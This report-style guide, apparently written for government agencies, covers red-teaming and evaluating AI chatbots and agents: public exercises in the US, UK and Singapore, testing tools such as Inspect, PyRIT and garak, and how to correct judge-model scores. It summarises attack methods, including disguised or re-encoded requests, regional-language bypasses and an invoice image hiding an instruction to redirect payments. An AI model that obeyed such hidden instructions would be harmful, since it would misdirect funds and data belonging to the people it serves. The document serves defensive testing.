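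ASD also suggests chaos testing, in which testers disrupt parts of a system to see how the rest responds, and red teaming several agents together. These exercises can reveal faults that don't lie in any single agent. For example, one agent might accept a false statement from an email and pass it to a second, which approves a payment because it treats the first agent's output as reliable. Several teams may own parts of that chain, so before the exercise the agency should extend the shared reference number in its logs to every agent and make one person responsible for any finding that involves more than one agent.

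## What have government red-teaming exercises found?

Governments in the United States, Britain and Singapore have run or sponsored several large red-teaming exercises since 2024, and participants found failures in every one whose results are public. The systems tested ranged from medical chatbots to AI agents that could make purchases. The results are a good guide to the kinds of failure an agency should look for, but much weaker evidence of how often those failures occur, because a count of findings doesn't account for the number of attempts.

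### Clinicians and medical chatbots

In autumn 2024, CDAO examined what could go wrong if military clinicians used language models to summarise clinical notes or asked a chatbot for medical advice. According to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025), more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three popular models and produced over 800 findings of possible bias or weakness.

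Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that evaluates AI with outside participants, ran the exercise. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), the organisers asked volunteers from the military health system's staff to imitate real work with fictional patients. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants' opinions of the companies would not affect the results. A spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but gave little detail. Such bias could mean, for example, that a summary keeps chest pain in a man's notes but drops it from a woman's. The public figures don't show how many of the 800 findings concerned bias, which of the two uses produced them, or whether one model did better than the others.

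Officials planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, which reproduces the department's announcement. This is a sensible use of the findings, but such a benchmark can make new models look safer than the ones it was built from. Suppose it consists of 100 prompts that made model A fail. Model A will probably fail most of them again, while an equally good rival with different weak points may fail only 40. The rival looks much safer because nobody searched for its faults. The benefits agency would have the same problem if it tested a new supplier's model with attacks that had worked on its current one. To compare the two fairly, its red team would need to spend equal time attacking each.

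The department also committed to following the risk practices in M-24-10 if it put these uses into service and the memorandum covered them. OMB replaced the memorandum three months later. CDAO was writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges CDAO to go further and set up a permanent repository of benchmarks, with red teaming before deployment.

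In a smaller exercise outside government in August 2024, clinicians and computer scientists at a machine-learning conference looked for realistic clinical prompts that led models to give harmful answers. The organisers then tested the weaknesses on all the models they had provided, according to *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*. Any agency could copy this step, which distinguishes a fault in one product from a fault that the agency would probably meet whichever supplier it chose.

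### NIST's public rounds

NIST's pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) compared red teaming with model testing, which uses scripted prompts, and field testing, in which people use an application normally. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were harmless substitutes for serious ones. A television guide had to avoid revealing plots, much as another system might have to protect private information. A meal planner had to respect people's dietary needs, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

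Humane Intelligence ran the red-team round online in September and October 2024, and any US resident aged 18 or over could join. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper by people who organised these exercises, reports 457 participants. An application failed if it released prohibited information or withheld permitted information. Withholding matters to a benefits agency too, since a chatbot that refuses to tell a claimant her appeal deadline can harm her as much as one that gives the wrong date. After each task, red teamers reported how many attacks they tried, how many worked and how much effort they needed.

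NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the highest risk:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each row is the highest of the other three. NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because their tasks differed. But each application received its highest risk score from a different kind of test. An agency that had tested the meal planner only by red teaming would have scored it 3.39 instead of 6.30. The trials were small (the scripted test of the meal planner had eight prompts), so they illustrate the value of combining methods but don't prove it.

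The 30 highest scorers in the online round then met in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Humane Intelligence ran this second round with a US government partner that it has not named. Four organisations supplied the models or applications, which included office software. Participants worked in two teams to cause failures in six categories from NIST's list of generative AI risks. They also judged whether the list helped with red teaming. In the blog post *Red Teaming 2*, one participant recalls attacking chatbots, a system that answers from documents and a video avatar generator.

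### Singapore's two challenges

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, was concerned that most tests of AI bias reflect Western societies. Its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how IMDA and its partner, Humane Intelligence, tested four language models for Asian stereotypes. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, took part in person in Singapore. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December.

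The experts first held workshops to decide which biases mattered most in their own countries. Indian participants chose caste, South Koreans added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants chose prejudice against younger people. The organisers then told everyone to behave like ordinary users. For example, participants could pose as a worker who doubted whether the firm should keep a colleague who might become pregnant, and ask how to raise this with the boss. They were not supposed to order a model to write a sexist story.

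A biased answer earned three points if it came in response to the first prompt, two for the second and one for the third. Participants could win bonuses for covering several types of bias, finding many examples of one type and using original approaches. Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers submitted in person and 1,887 of the 3,104 submitted online.

In the in-person round, 86.1 per cent of the accepted examples of bias needed only one prompt. Questions about flattering traits, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well. This is good evidence that bias can appear in everyday use, but the exact percentage partly reflects the scoring, which gave three times as many points for one prompt as for three. IMDA kept conversations short because it wanted to build benchmarks from single questions, but this gave participants little chance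 to find failures that appear only late in a conversation.

Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successes. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced this figure and calls the results indicative. Without the number of attempts in each language, nobody can tell how much weaker the models' safeguards were outside English.

The second challenge, in January 2026, recorded success rates. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) says that more than 80 experts from 14 countries spent three hours trying to make seven simulated applications leak data or take forbidden actions. They attacked each application in English and in a regional language. A hidden piece of text, called a flag, proved that an attack had worked.

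| Type of attack | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Disguising the aim through language or phrasing | 48% | 59% |
| Altering spelling or encoding | 22% | 53% |
| Using authority or social custom | 38% | 26% |
| Presenting the request as a legitimate task | 46% | 47% |

The regional applications were much weaker than the English ones against altered text, but they did better against appeals to authority and about the same against false tasks. IMDA says the English applications identified attackers' intent effectively, but disguised requests worked nearly half the time. The rates cannot predict how a real service would perform, because the designers built weaknesses into the applications, and one had no meaningful safeguards.

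An agency can still learn from how the applications failed. Several could use tools. One of these was a vending-machine assistant that could complete purchases, and another was a system that processed invoices. In the invoice task, an image that looked normal to people contained an instruction to change the payment account. Other weaknesses were in the surrounding software, so testing the language model alone would have missed them.

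The challenge also suggests that an agency should test each language separately. Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness in their own language and finished the easy tasks within 30 minutes, but Vietnamese prompts did not work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay. IMDA recommends involving native speakers and testing mixed-language messages. It also recommends repeating each prompt, because identical prompts leaked data on some attempts but not others.

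IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an early summary, reports that a participant needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to extract data in English, but succeeded at once in Khmer. This comparison calls for caution because it reflects one person's experience and the published accounts conflict. The summary shows a logical argument in English and a simple question in Khmer, whereas the later report states that the participant used the same generic prompt in both. If the prompts differed, technique as well as language could explain the result.

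### Competitions against AI agents

Public competitions attract far more attempts than an agency could afford to make itself. In the spring of 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan held a month-long challenge in which participants tried to provoke 44 kinds of harmful behaviour in AI agents. Their 1.8 million attempts on 22 models succeeded 62,000 times, and Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025).

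That is a success rate of about 3.4 per cent, but an attacker can try many times and learn from each failure.

CAISI, Gray Swan and others analysed a competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents through hidden instructions. Participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models. They broke every model at least once, but many more attacks succeeded on some models than on others. More capable models were not always more secure, so an agency should not assume that a supplier's newest model is its safest.

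Some attacks worked across many models and tasks. Attacks that had defeated the more robust models were particularly likely to defeat weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. The benefits agency could use this to choose its first tests. It would learn little if its agent resisted old attacks that had defeated weak models, because attacks that had defeated strong models are a much harder test. CAISI wrote that it would also receive data from the competition, which it could use to improve its own security measurements.

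### What different participants find

No exercise gave the public, subject experts and security specialists the same system and instructions, so any comparison between these groups is rough. In Singapore's first challenge, the experts who attended in person produced about 25 accepted examples each, and the online participants produced about six each. The two groups differed in time, setting and training as well as knowledge.

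Testers from different fields differ most clearly in the kinds of failure they can recognise. A clinician can notice that a fluent summary omits a symptom that changes the diagnosis. A linguist can recognise an insult that looks harmless in translation. Security specialists look for ways to take control of a system. OpenAI said that work with NIST had yielded insights into two novel vulnerabilities, CyberScoop reported. One such vulnerability could matter more than hundreds of biased answers if it let an attacker change claimants' bank details.

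Members of the public contribute a wider range of experience, but they may struggle to find technical faults. Even among the selected experts in Singapore in 2026, only six completed all seven tasks in both languages, though everyone completed at least one in each. An agency that relied on volunteers could therefore find many bad answers but miss a fault that gives an attacker access to its files.

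How participants are chosen also affects what an exercise finds. The clinicians in the military pilot were volunteers, who may be more interested in AI than their colleagues and quicker to notice its mistakes. The CAMLIS team had proved its skill by attacking applications for television, meals and travel, which does not show that its members knew how office software can harm people. For the benefits chatbot, a competition might attract good puzzle-solvers but few exhausted carers, so the agency would have to recruit carers directly and pay them for their time.

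### Who decides what counts as a failure

An agency should know whether a red-teaming total counts submissions or findings that someone has checked. Annotators in Singapore's first challenge rejected about two in five submissions. Officials described the 800 medical findings as "potential" vulnerabilities and biases. If reviewers had rejected the same share of those, about 480 would have remained, though this is an illustration and not an estimate, because the two exercises had different rules.

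NIST's figures show how much judgements can vary. Its annotators assessed conversations from all three kinds of ARIA test. In uncalibrated assessments, they recorded 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not decide on another 111. The share of violations was therefore between 25 per cent, if none of the undecided cases were violations, and 40 per cent, if all of them were. In calibrated assessments, annotators recorded 49 violations out of 267, or 18 per cent. The two sets differ greatly in size, so calibration may not fully explain the lower share.

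*Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes another public exercise in which judges worked all weekend to assess every report by hand. Even with this much review, CSET considers many decisions about what counts as a harm deeply subjective.

Singapore's flags avoided most of these disputes because a participant either obtained the secret text or did not. Flags work for leaks and forbidden transactions, but they can't be used to judge whether advice to a carer was misleading. For such advice, the benefits agency could have two caseworkers mark each submission separately, and the agency could then publish how often they disagreed.

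### CSET's criticisms and the organisers' answers

In December 2024, CSET held a workshop on AI testing with people from universities, government and companies. It concluded that people often treat red teaming as a guarantee of safety when it is only an indicator of how a system might fail. Its first recommendation for better measurement is to attack the same model with and without its safeguards. Suppose the red team gets harmful answers from the benefits chatbot in 12 of 300 attempts with the agency's filters on. If it gets 15 of 300 with them off, the filters have made little difference, but if it gets 150, they block most of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The agency can switch off its own filters, but not the restraints that the supplier trained into the model.

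CSET also suggests measuring edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. If a successful attack on release 1.4 needs only three changed characters to work on release 1.5, the repair was probably superficial. The measure has limits, because adding "not" to a sentence changes only a few characters but reverses its meaning.

Kennedy and colleagues accept that red teaming does not solve every problem, but their exercises respond to two criticisms. One is that companies' own teams lack diversity and independence, which the organisers addressed by recruiting widely. The other is that general lists of harms do not suit particular places. For example, the American benchmark that IMDA used as a starting point covers nine kinds of social bias, but not caste. Singapore's workshops dealt with this criticism well.

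These answers are persuasive if the purpose is to discover more kinds of harm. They don't address CSET's concern about measurement, because a diverse group of volunteers can still produce a number with no baseline. In the medical pilot, for instance, officials described comparing three models with one another, not with clinicians who summarise notes unaided. The pilot could therefore reveal faults in the summaries, but not whether patients would be safer without them.

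CSET's second criticism is that most exercises test a model on its own, although many risks depend on the system around it. It recommends testing whole systems and adding limited releases to ordinary users. The CAMLIS exercise and Singapore's second challenge moved in this direction. CSET also proposes listing what a system may do, instead of everything it must not do. The chatbot, for example, could be allowed only to explain the agency's 12 benefits, quote the current rules and pass other questions to staff. Anything else would count as a failure, which would make marking easier.

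In practice, the organisers and CSET may disagree most about how often to repeat exercises. CSET wants regular exercises, because one exercise tests a system at only one moment. Kennedy and colleagues, who include a member of IMDA's staff, argue that most places that develop AI could adopt their approach on a large scale. Yet IMDA found human red teaming and annotation very resource-intensive and began to explore automation. An agency can probably run a large public exercise occasionally, but not after every update to its chatbot.

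### Unpublished results and missing repairs

CSET's workshop participants wanted more openness about red teaming, but recognised that companies need to protect their proprietary data and security. Governments have not always been more open than companies. In *unofficial publication* (2025), a CAMLIS participant says that the team's report on its attacks was never published. The participant hints, without offering evidence, that the change of US administration in January 2025 was the reason. *Wired* published a story about the work in August 2025.

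Singh and colleagues identify two ways the public can engage with red teaming, by overseeing what happens to the findings and by taking part to learn how AI fails. Participants at CAMLIS may well have learned a great deal, but outsiders cannot oversee the findings because they cannot read them. NIST did publish its ARIA report, with instructions, questionnaires and example scores. In June 2026, NIST's resource page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, listed plans, software and workshop material, but no test data that other researchers could re-score.

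Some secrecy is reasonable because publishing every attack would help criminals. An agency could publish the number of attempts, the categories of failure, the marking rules and how often markers disagreed, and keep the working attacks in a restricted file. Singapore's 2026 report goes further by including some attacks, which was less risky because the applications were simulations.

The public record contains even less about repairs. CSET notes that red teaming measures security and does not by itself improve it. IMDA suggests fixes for each weakness it found, such as filters that inspect answers before users see them, but it does not report retesting the applications after repairs. Organisers of public exercises often cannot repair the systems themselves because other organisations own them.

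A government agency is better placed because it controls much of the system it tests and can repeat an attack after each fix. If the fault is in a rented model, the agency can report it to the supplier, ask for a repair date and withdraw the affected function until the system passes a retest.

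## Which red-teaming and evaluation tools can an agency use?

Repeating tests and attacks by hand after every change soon takes more time than an agency has. If the benefits chatbot's team asks each of its 200 regression questions ten times for every new release, a caseworker would need about 67 hours to mark the 2,000 answers. Software can send the questions, mark many of the answers and keep the records.

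Several public bodies and companies offer free red-teaming and evaluation tools, and agencies can usually choose which to use. In Britain, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* advises departments to choose tools based on their testing needs and risk assessments. It suggests that teams evaluating language models consider Inspect, from the AI Security Institute, but does not require any particular tool.

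### How the tools work

Most of these tools have the same five parts. A connection passes messages to the system under test and collects the replies. A store of test inputs supplies the questions or attacks, and another module varies them, for example by translating or paraphrasing. A scorer decides whether each reply is acceptable, and a log keeps what other people need to repeat the run. The parts have different names in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, Microsoft's *PyRIT*, NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* and the AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot*:

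| Part | Inspect | PyRIT | garak | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Model provider | Target | Generator | Connector |
| Test inputs | Dataset | Dataset | Probe | Dataset |
| Variation | Solver | Converter | Buff | Attack module |
| Scoring | Scorer | Scorer | Detector | Metric |
| Log | Evaluation log | Memory | Report and hit log | Results file |

The match is only approximate. An Inspect solver, for instance, also obtains the answer, and can hold a whole conversation to do so.

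Suppose a tester wants to know whether the chatbot applies the savings limit correctly to carers. The dataset contains the question "I look after my mother and have 9,000 saved. Can I claim?" and the correct verdict. The variation module adds a version with spelling mistakes and one in another language. The tool sends each of the three versions to the test copy of the chatbot five times, and the scorer compares the 15 verdicts with the correct one. If the log includes the chatbot's version and settings, a colleague can run the same test on the next release.

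Some tools also use each reply to choose the next message. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes the usual method, in which an attacking model writes a prompt, scores the reply, revises the prompt and tries again. Two runs may produce different prompts, so the team has to save the successful prompts to use them as regression tests.

Testers need to understand how a tool counts results before they quote them. For each detector, garak prints the number of answers that seemed acceptable and the total number of answers. It requests five answers to each prompt by default, so a result of 840 out of 840 comes from 168 prompts, not 840 independent trials. The detector may also have missed some failures.

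### The main tools

Inspect is probably the most general of the tools. A tester can write an evaluation as a short program or choose from more than 200 existing ones. Inspect can also run AI agents in a sandbox, with limits on messages, time and cost. The institute provides a way for a person to attempt the same computing tasks as the agent, which gives the agency a human baseline.

Project Moonshot combines benchmarks with red teaming. IMDA launched it, and the AI Verify Foundation, an open-source community that IMDA set up in 2023, has developed it further. According to IMDA, the current version fits into the automated pipeline that developers use to check and publish new versions of software. The chatbot's team could therefore run the same safety tests automatically on every release.

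IMDA's Starter Kit, published in January 2026, is this year's main official addition to these tools. It contains voluntary guidance for testing applications built on language models, and software for the tests is gradually being added to Moonshot. The guidance covers five risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. Testers first examine the output of the whole application. If the results are poor, they test components such as the search tool and the filters to find the cause.

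Moonshot's tests cover all of these risks except biased decisions. IMDA recommends no general benchmark for those because fairness depends on context. The first tests suit question-and-answer applications like the benefits chatbot. IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These numbers are enough to reveal common faults but not to measure accuracy precisely, since a score of 92 per cent on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 7.5 points.

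An agency should also set its own pass marks. In an older version of Moonshot, one test for toxic language gave an A to any score from 0 to 19 (lower was better), but a benefits agency might find a score of 19 unacceptable.

The US defence tools are mainly for image models. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a set of slides from 2024, describes the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of programming libraries from several developers. It focuses initially on models that classify images or detect objects. One library adds realistic disturbances to images, and another uses a model's outputs to find probable mistakes in the labels that people gave the test data. The benefits agency would not need JATIC for its chatbot, but it could use similar methods to find out how much blur or shadow a model tolerates when reading scanned letters.

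NIST's *Dioptra* is a platform for designing, running and tracking experiments, so a team has to bring or build many of its own tests. It can also give a red team controlled access to a model. NIST expects developers, buyers and auditors to use it. SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reported in 2024 that NIST originally built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, and that users could adapt it to other kinds of machine learning.

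Garak and PyRIT are mainly for red teaming. Garak has more than 190 probes for known weaknesses, so it is useful for a broad scan before human red teamers start work. PyRIT can also run automatic scans, but it gives people more control. Red teamers can use its graphical interface to converse with the system being tested, record what they find and share it with colleagues.

The table arranges the tools by the testing stage at which an agency would probably use them. The licence information for PyRIT comes from AppSec Santa, a website about security software, and the other details come from the tools' owners.

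| Stage | Tool, owner and licence | Systems it supports | Maintenance in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model and its data | JATIC, CDAO; partly open source | Mainly image classifiers and object detectors | Unclear, as the public slides date from 2024 |
| Comparing models during development, purchase or audit | Dioptra, NIST; CC BY 4.0 where copyright applies | Machine-learning models, with plugins for new types | Version 1.1.0 was current in May |
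| Functional and regression tests | Inspect, UK AI Security Institute; MIT | Rented and local language models, and agents | Active; new evaluations in November |
| Safety checks on each release | Moonshot, AI Verify Foundation; Apache 2.0 | Applications built on language models | General release available; the foundation still promoted it in November |
| Scan for known weaknesses | garak, NVIDIA; Apache 2.0 | Rented and local language models, applications and agents | Version 0.18.0 was current in December |
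| Automated and human-led red teaming | PyRIT, Microsoft; MIT | Models, whole applications and websites | Version 1.2.1 was current in December |

The MIT and Apache licences let an agency use and change the software without paying. A US agency interested in JATIC should ask the CDAO's successor office which libraries it still maintains. The table leaves out NIST's AI Technology Evaluation because it is a testing service, not software that an agency can install.

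### When a model marks the answers

Software can mark some answers with a simple rule, such as checking whether the answer contains the correct payment of 84.20 a week. A rule like this can't check whether an explanation would mislead a carer, so many tools use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's outputs.

Judge models make errors too. IMDA warns that they may give different verdicts on the same answer, score longer answers higher, or have the same weakness the test is meant to find. For example, a judge that misinterprets a benefit rule will approve answers that make the same mistake. The AI Security Institute notes in its tutorial that one of Inspect's standard scorers uses the model under test as its own judge unless the tester names another, which the benefits agency should do.

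If the agency knows how often the judge is wrong, it can correct the total. Suppose a judge marks 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and flags 120 as bad. In earlier checks, it caught 90 per cent of bad answers and cleared 95 per cent of good ones, so it wrongly flags 5 per cent of good answers. If B is the number of bad answers, then:

0.90 × B + 0.05 × (1,000 − B) = 120

This gives B ≈ 82, so the estimated rate of bad answers is about 8.2 per cent, not 12. About 74 of the 120 flags are correct and 46 are false alarms, and the judge misses about eight bad answers.

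*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the general formula:

true rate = (share flagged + share of good answers cleared − 1) ÷ (share of bad answers caught + share of good answers cleared − 1)

For the chatbot, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 0.082. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the method to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

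The correction can change what an agency concludes about a repair. Suppose the judge flags 120 answers from release 1.4 and 90 from release 1.5. Flags fall by a quarter, but the estimated number of bad answers falls by more than 40 per cent, from 82 to 47. The raw count understates the improvement because the number of false alarms hardly changes.

The agency has to measure the judge's error rates itself, by comparing the judge's verdicts with caseworkers' verdicts on a calibration set of answers. If the set contains 100 bad answers and 100 good ones, the estimate of 8.2 per cent has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the good answers. They far outnumber the bad ones in the test, so a small error in the judge's measured pass rate for them has a large effect. With 400 good answers in the calibration set, the margin falls to about 3.4 points.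 *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* includes a method for deciding how many answers of each kind to mark.

Marking those 500 answers would take a caseworker nearly 17 hours. She could instead mark 500 randomly chosen answers from the chatbot and estimate the failure rate directly, with a margin of about 2.4 points. The judge may therefore save no work on a single test, but it saves time when the agency can reuse the calibration set for many releases.

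That reuse is risky because the judge's error rates may change with the system it is marking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this as the main danger when evaluators use one calibration set for several models. Suppose a rival supplier's model is wrong as often as the current one but writes shorter answers. If the judge is biased towards long answers, it might clear only 90 per cent of the rival's good ones. It would then flag about 166 of 1,000 answers, and the old correction would put the rival's failure rate at 13.6 per cent instead of 8.2. The agency could reject an equally good supplier because its model writes shorter answers. To avoid this, caseworkers should mark some answers from each model.

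Finding enough bad answers for calibration is also hard. At a failure rate of 8 per cent, caseworkers would have to read about 1,250 ordinary answers to collect 100 bad ones. They could add failures from earlier red teaming, but those may be more obvious than everyday mistakes and make the judge look more accurate than it is.

A formula cannot correct for a very inaccurate judge. If a judge flags 60 per cent of bad answers and passes only 50 per cent of good ones, the formula's denominator is 0.1, so a change of one percentage point in the share of answers flagged moves the estimate by ten points. The agency should replace that judge or have people do the marking.

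The correction also estimates only the total number of bad answers and does not identify them. A caseworker could read all 120 flagged answers in four hours and find most of the bad ones, but the eight that the judge missed would be among the other 880. She should read some of those too, starting with subjects where a mistake would do the most harm. IMDA likewise wants experts to check a sample of automated verdicts, and it advises testers to start with a small run, because a very low score sometimes comes from errors in the judge's verdicts.

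### Automated and human red teaming

Automated tools can make thousands of attempts in the time a person needs for a few dozen, but there is little good evidence on whether tools or people find more flaws. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested defences for language models with both approaches, found both important but hard to compare fairly. Human participants range from experts to beginners, so their average result can understate what a skilled attacker would achieve, and an automated attempt costs far less than a human one.

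Suppose an automated tool finds its first weakness in the chatbot after 5,000 attempts and two hours, while a red teamer finds one after 40 attempts and six hours. The time matters more if the agency wants to know how long the chatbot would withstand an attack, but the number of attempts matters more if the service blocks a user after 50 suspicious messages.

*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an automated system in which a tester states the goals in ordinary language and an AI agent assembles and runs the attacks. In the developers' case study, the system made 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, in about three hours. About 85 per cent succeeded, and the system classified 232 findings as critical. The developers say that people spend weeks assembling attacks by hand, but the case study did not directly compare the system with a human team.

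It also leaves people with many findings to check. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each critical finding, 232 findings take nearly 39 hours, or about a working week. Many of them may describe the same weakness. An agency that buys such a tool should budget for this checking as well as for the software.

A fairer comparison would give a human team and a tool the same access and the same budget, including staff time, and have the same experts check both sets of findings. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes six measures for automated methods that would also work for people:

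- the number of distinct, confirmed weaknesses found per hour
- the range of threats covered
- the severity of the findings
- the share of false alarms, which experts estimate by checking a sample
- the share of findings that testers can reproduce
- how far the findings differ from attacks that are already known

A tool may well work faster and cover a wider range than experienced caseworkers, who may find fewer but more serious weaknesses. The single success rate that many suppliers advertise would not show this difference.

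Developers of large models already combine human and automated red teaming. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Google uses models as attackers and judges to complement its human red teams. Google found that automation considerably shortened the time between discovering a problem and reducing it, partly because the attacks also provided new test and training data. This is Google's account of its own process, but an agency could plausibly benefit too, because a tool can retry every known attack as soon as a fix is ready.

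A chatbot tested in Singapore is closer to a public service. The testing company Prism Eval used an automated tool on Changi Airport's chatbot, which answers travellers' questions about matters such as check-in and transport. The tool rewrote its prompts based on the chatbot's answers and looked for six kinds of harmful behaviour, including misinformation and discrimination. IMDA concluded that future tests should add more techniques specific to the chatbot's setting.

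The benefits agency would have the same need. A general tool can test whether the chatbot insults people, but it is unlikely to check whether the chatbot tells a carer to wait until next month to apply, which could cost her four weeks' money. A caseworker would think of that immediately and could write the first version of the test, which the tool could then vary and repeat on every release.

### Choosing a tool

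An agency that works on a closed network, with no connection to the internet, has to bring in everything it needs before testing starts, including the tool, the test questions and any judge model. Inspect, garak and PyRIT can test models on an agency's own computers, and agencies can install Dioptra and Moonshot as containers, which package a program with the other software it needs. But many ready-made tests download their questions from a public website, so staff should do a trial run with the connection switched off.

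Security staff also need to check the software itself. Developers distribute several of these tools through the Python Package Index, a public software library that does not audit uploads. The current releases from Microsoft and NVIDIA have no provenance records there showing the files' origin. Staff can compare each file with its published checksum, a digital fingerprint, but this only confirms that their copy matches the published file. For a sensitive network, they should also examine the code.

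Free software can still send an agency's data to other companies. If the chatbot's testers use real claimants' questions and a judge model from a second supplier, that supplier receives the questions and the answers. The logs are also sensitive because they contain claimants' details and working attacks. PyRIT can store its records in a file on the tester's computer or in a cloud database, and the agency should choose deliberately between them. NIST describes detailed access controls for Dioptra as "coming soon", so an agency with several confidential projects might install it separately for each one.

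The tool must also be able to test the whole system, not just the rented language model. PyRIT can operate a website through an automated browser, much as a claimant would. Garak can send messages to a complete application, and Moonshot users can write a connector to their own application.

Inspect is the most natural starting point for testing the agent that updates claimants' records, because it can give an agent tools inside a sandbox and then examine the result. The Starter Kit leaves tests for agents to future versions. *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, examines PyRIT's support for testing agents through hands-on tests and a gap analysis. Its scenarios include corrupted memory, misuse of tools and attacks on several agents at once. An agency should read the gap analysis before it relies on PyRIT to test agents.

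An agency's staff may lack the skills to use some otherwise suitable tools. Testers need some programming to write new evaluations in Inspect, and they run garak by typing commands. PyRIT's graphical interface and Dioptra's web interface are easier for a caseworker or a lawyer, though someone technical still has to install them. CDAO said testers' lack of AI knowledge was a key problem in American defence, and it wanted its guidance to take people without a machine-learning background 80 to 90 per cent of the way. An agency with no programmers could instead hire a testing company, and the AI Verify Foundation runs an accreditation programme for such companies.

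For repeatable results, the agency has to record the versions of both the tool and the chatbot. The release list for *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten new versions in September 2026, and the separate library of evaluations, *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), changed again in November. Frequent updates are a good sign of maintenance, but they can make results hard to compare. If a new version of garak has 20 more probes, the chatbot may fail more tests even if it has not become worse. The team should use the same version of the tool throughout a round of testing. When it upgrades, it should run the old and new versions on the same release of the chatbot to see how much of any change comes from the tool.

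The software may be free, but the supplier will probably charge for every answer the chatbot produces during testing. If the agency ran 190 probes averaging 100 prompts each and requested five answers to every prompt, the chatbot would produce 95,000 answers, more than nine weeks of its normal traffic. The team could run the full set before a major release and a small selection after minor changes.

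Before committing to a tool, the agency can try it on faults it already knows about. For example, the team could restore an old release of its chatbot with ten confirmed weaknesses, give each candidate tool two days of a tester's time, and count how many of the ten it finds. The team should also count false alarms, because someone has to check each one.

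## How well do agencies carry out their strategies, and what gets in the way?

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that their high-impact AI followed OMB's minimum practices, or stop using it. FedScoop, in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had finished, others were still working on it, and several had published nothing new.

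| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from text, and reported full compliance |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring rules and no completed independent review |
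| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory |

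These replies don't yield a compliance rate because the agencies reported different things. The deadline does seem to have changed some behaviour, since Veterans Affairs took four systems out of use. But the department may have done this because the systems performed badly or because it had not finished the paperwork, and the public entries do not show which.

Homeland Security's silence matters more than that of a department with only office tools, because its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's work for more than 50 days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

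Government-wide figures look worse. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI in 41 agencies' inventories for 2025, 445 of them high-impact. More than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risks. Several agencies added details around the April deadline, so the share may have fallen since.

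All of this evidence is American, and it reveals little about Britain or Australia, where much of the guidance is voluntary.

### What an inventory entry can prove

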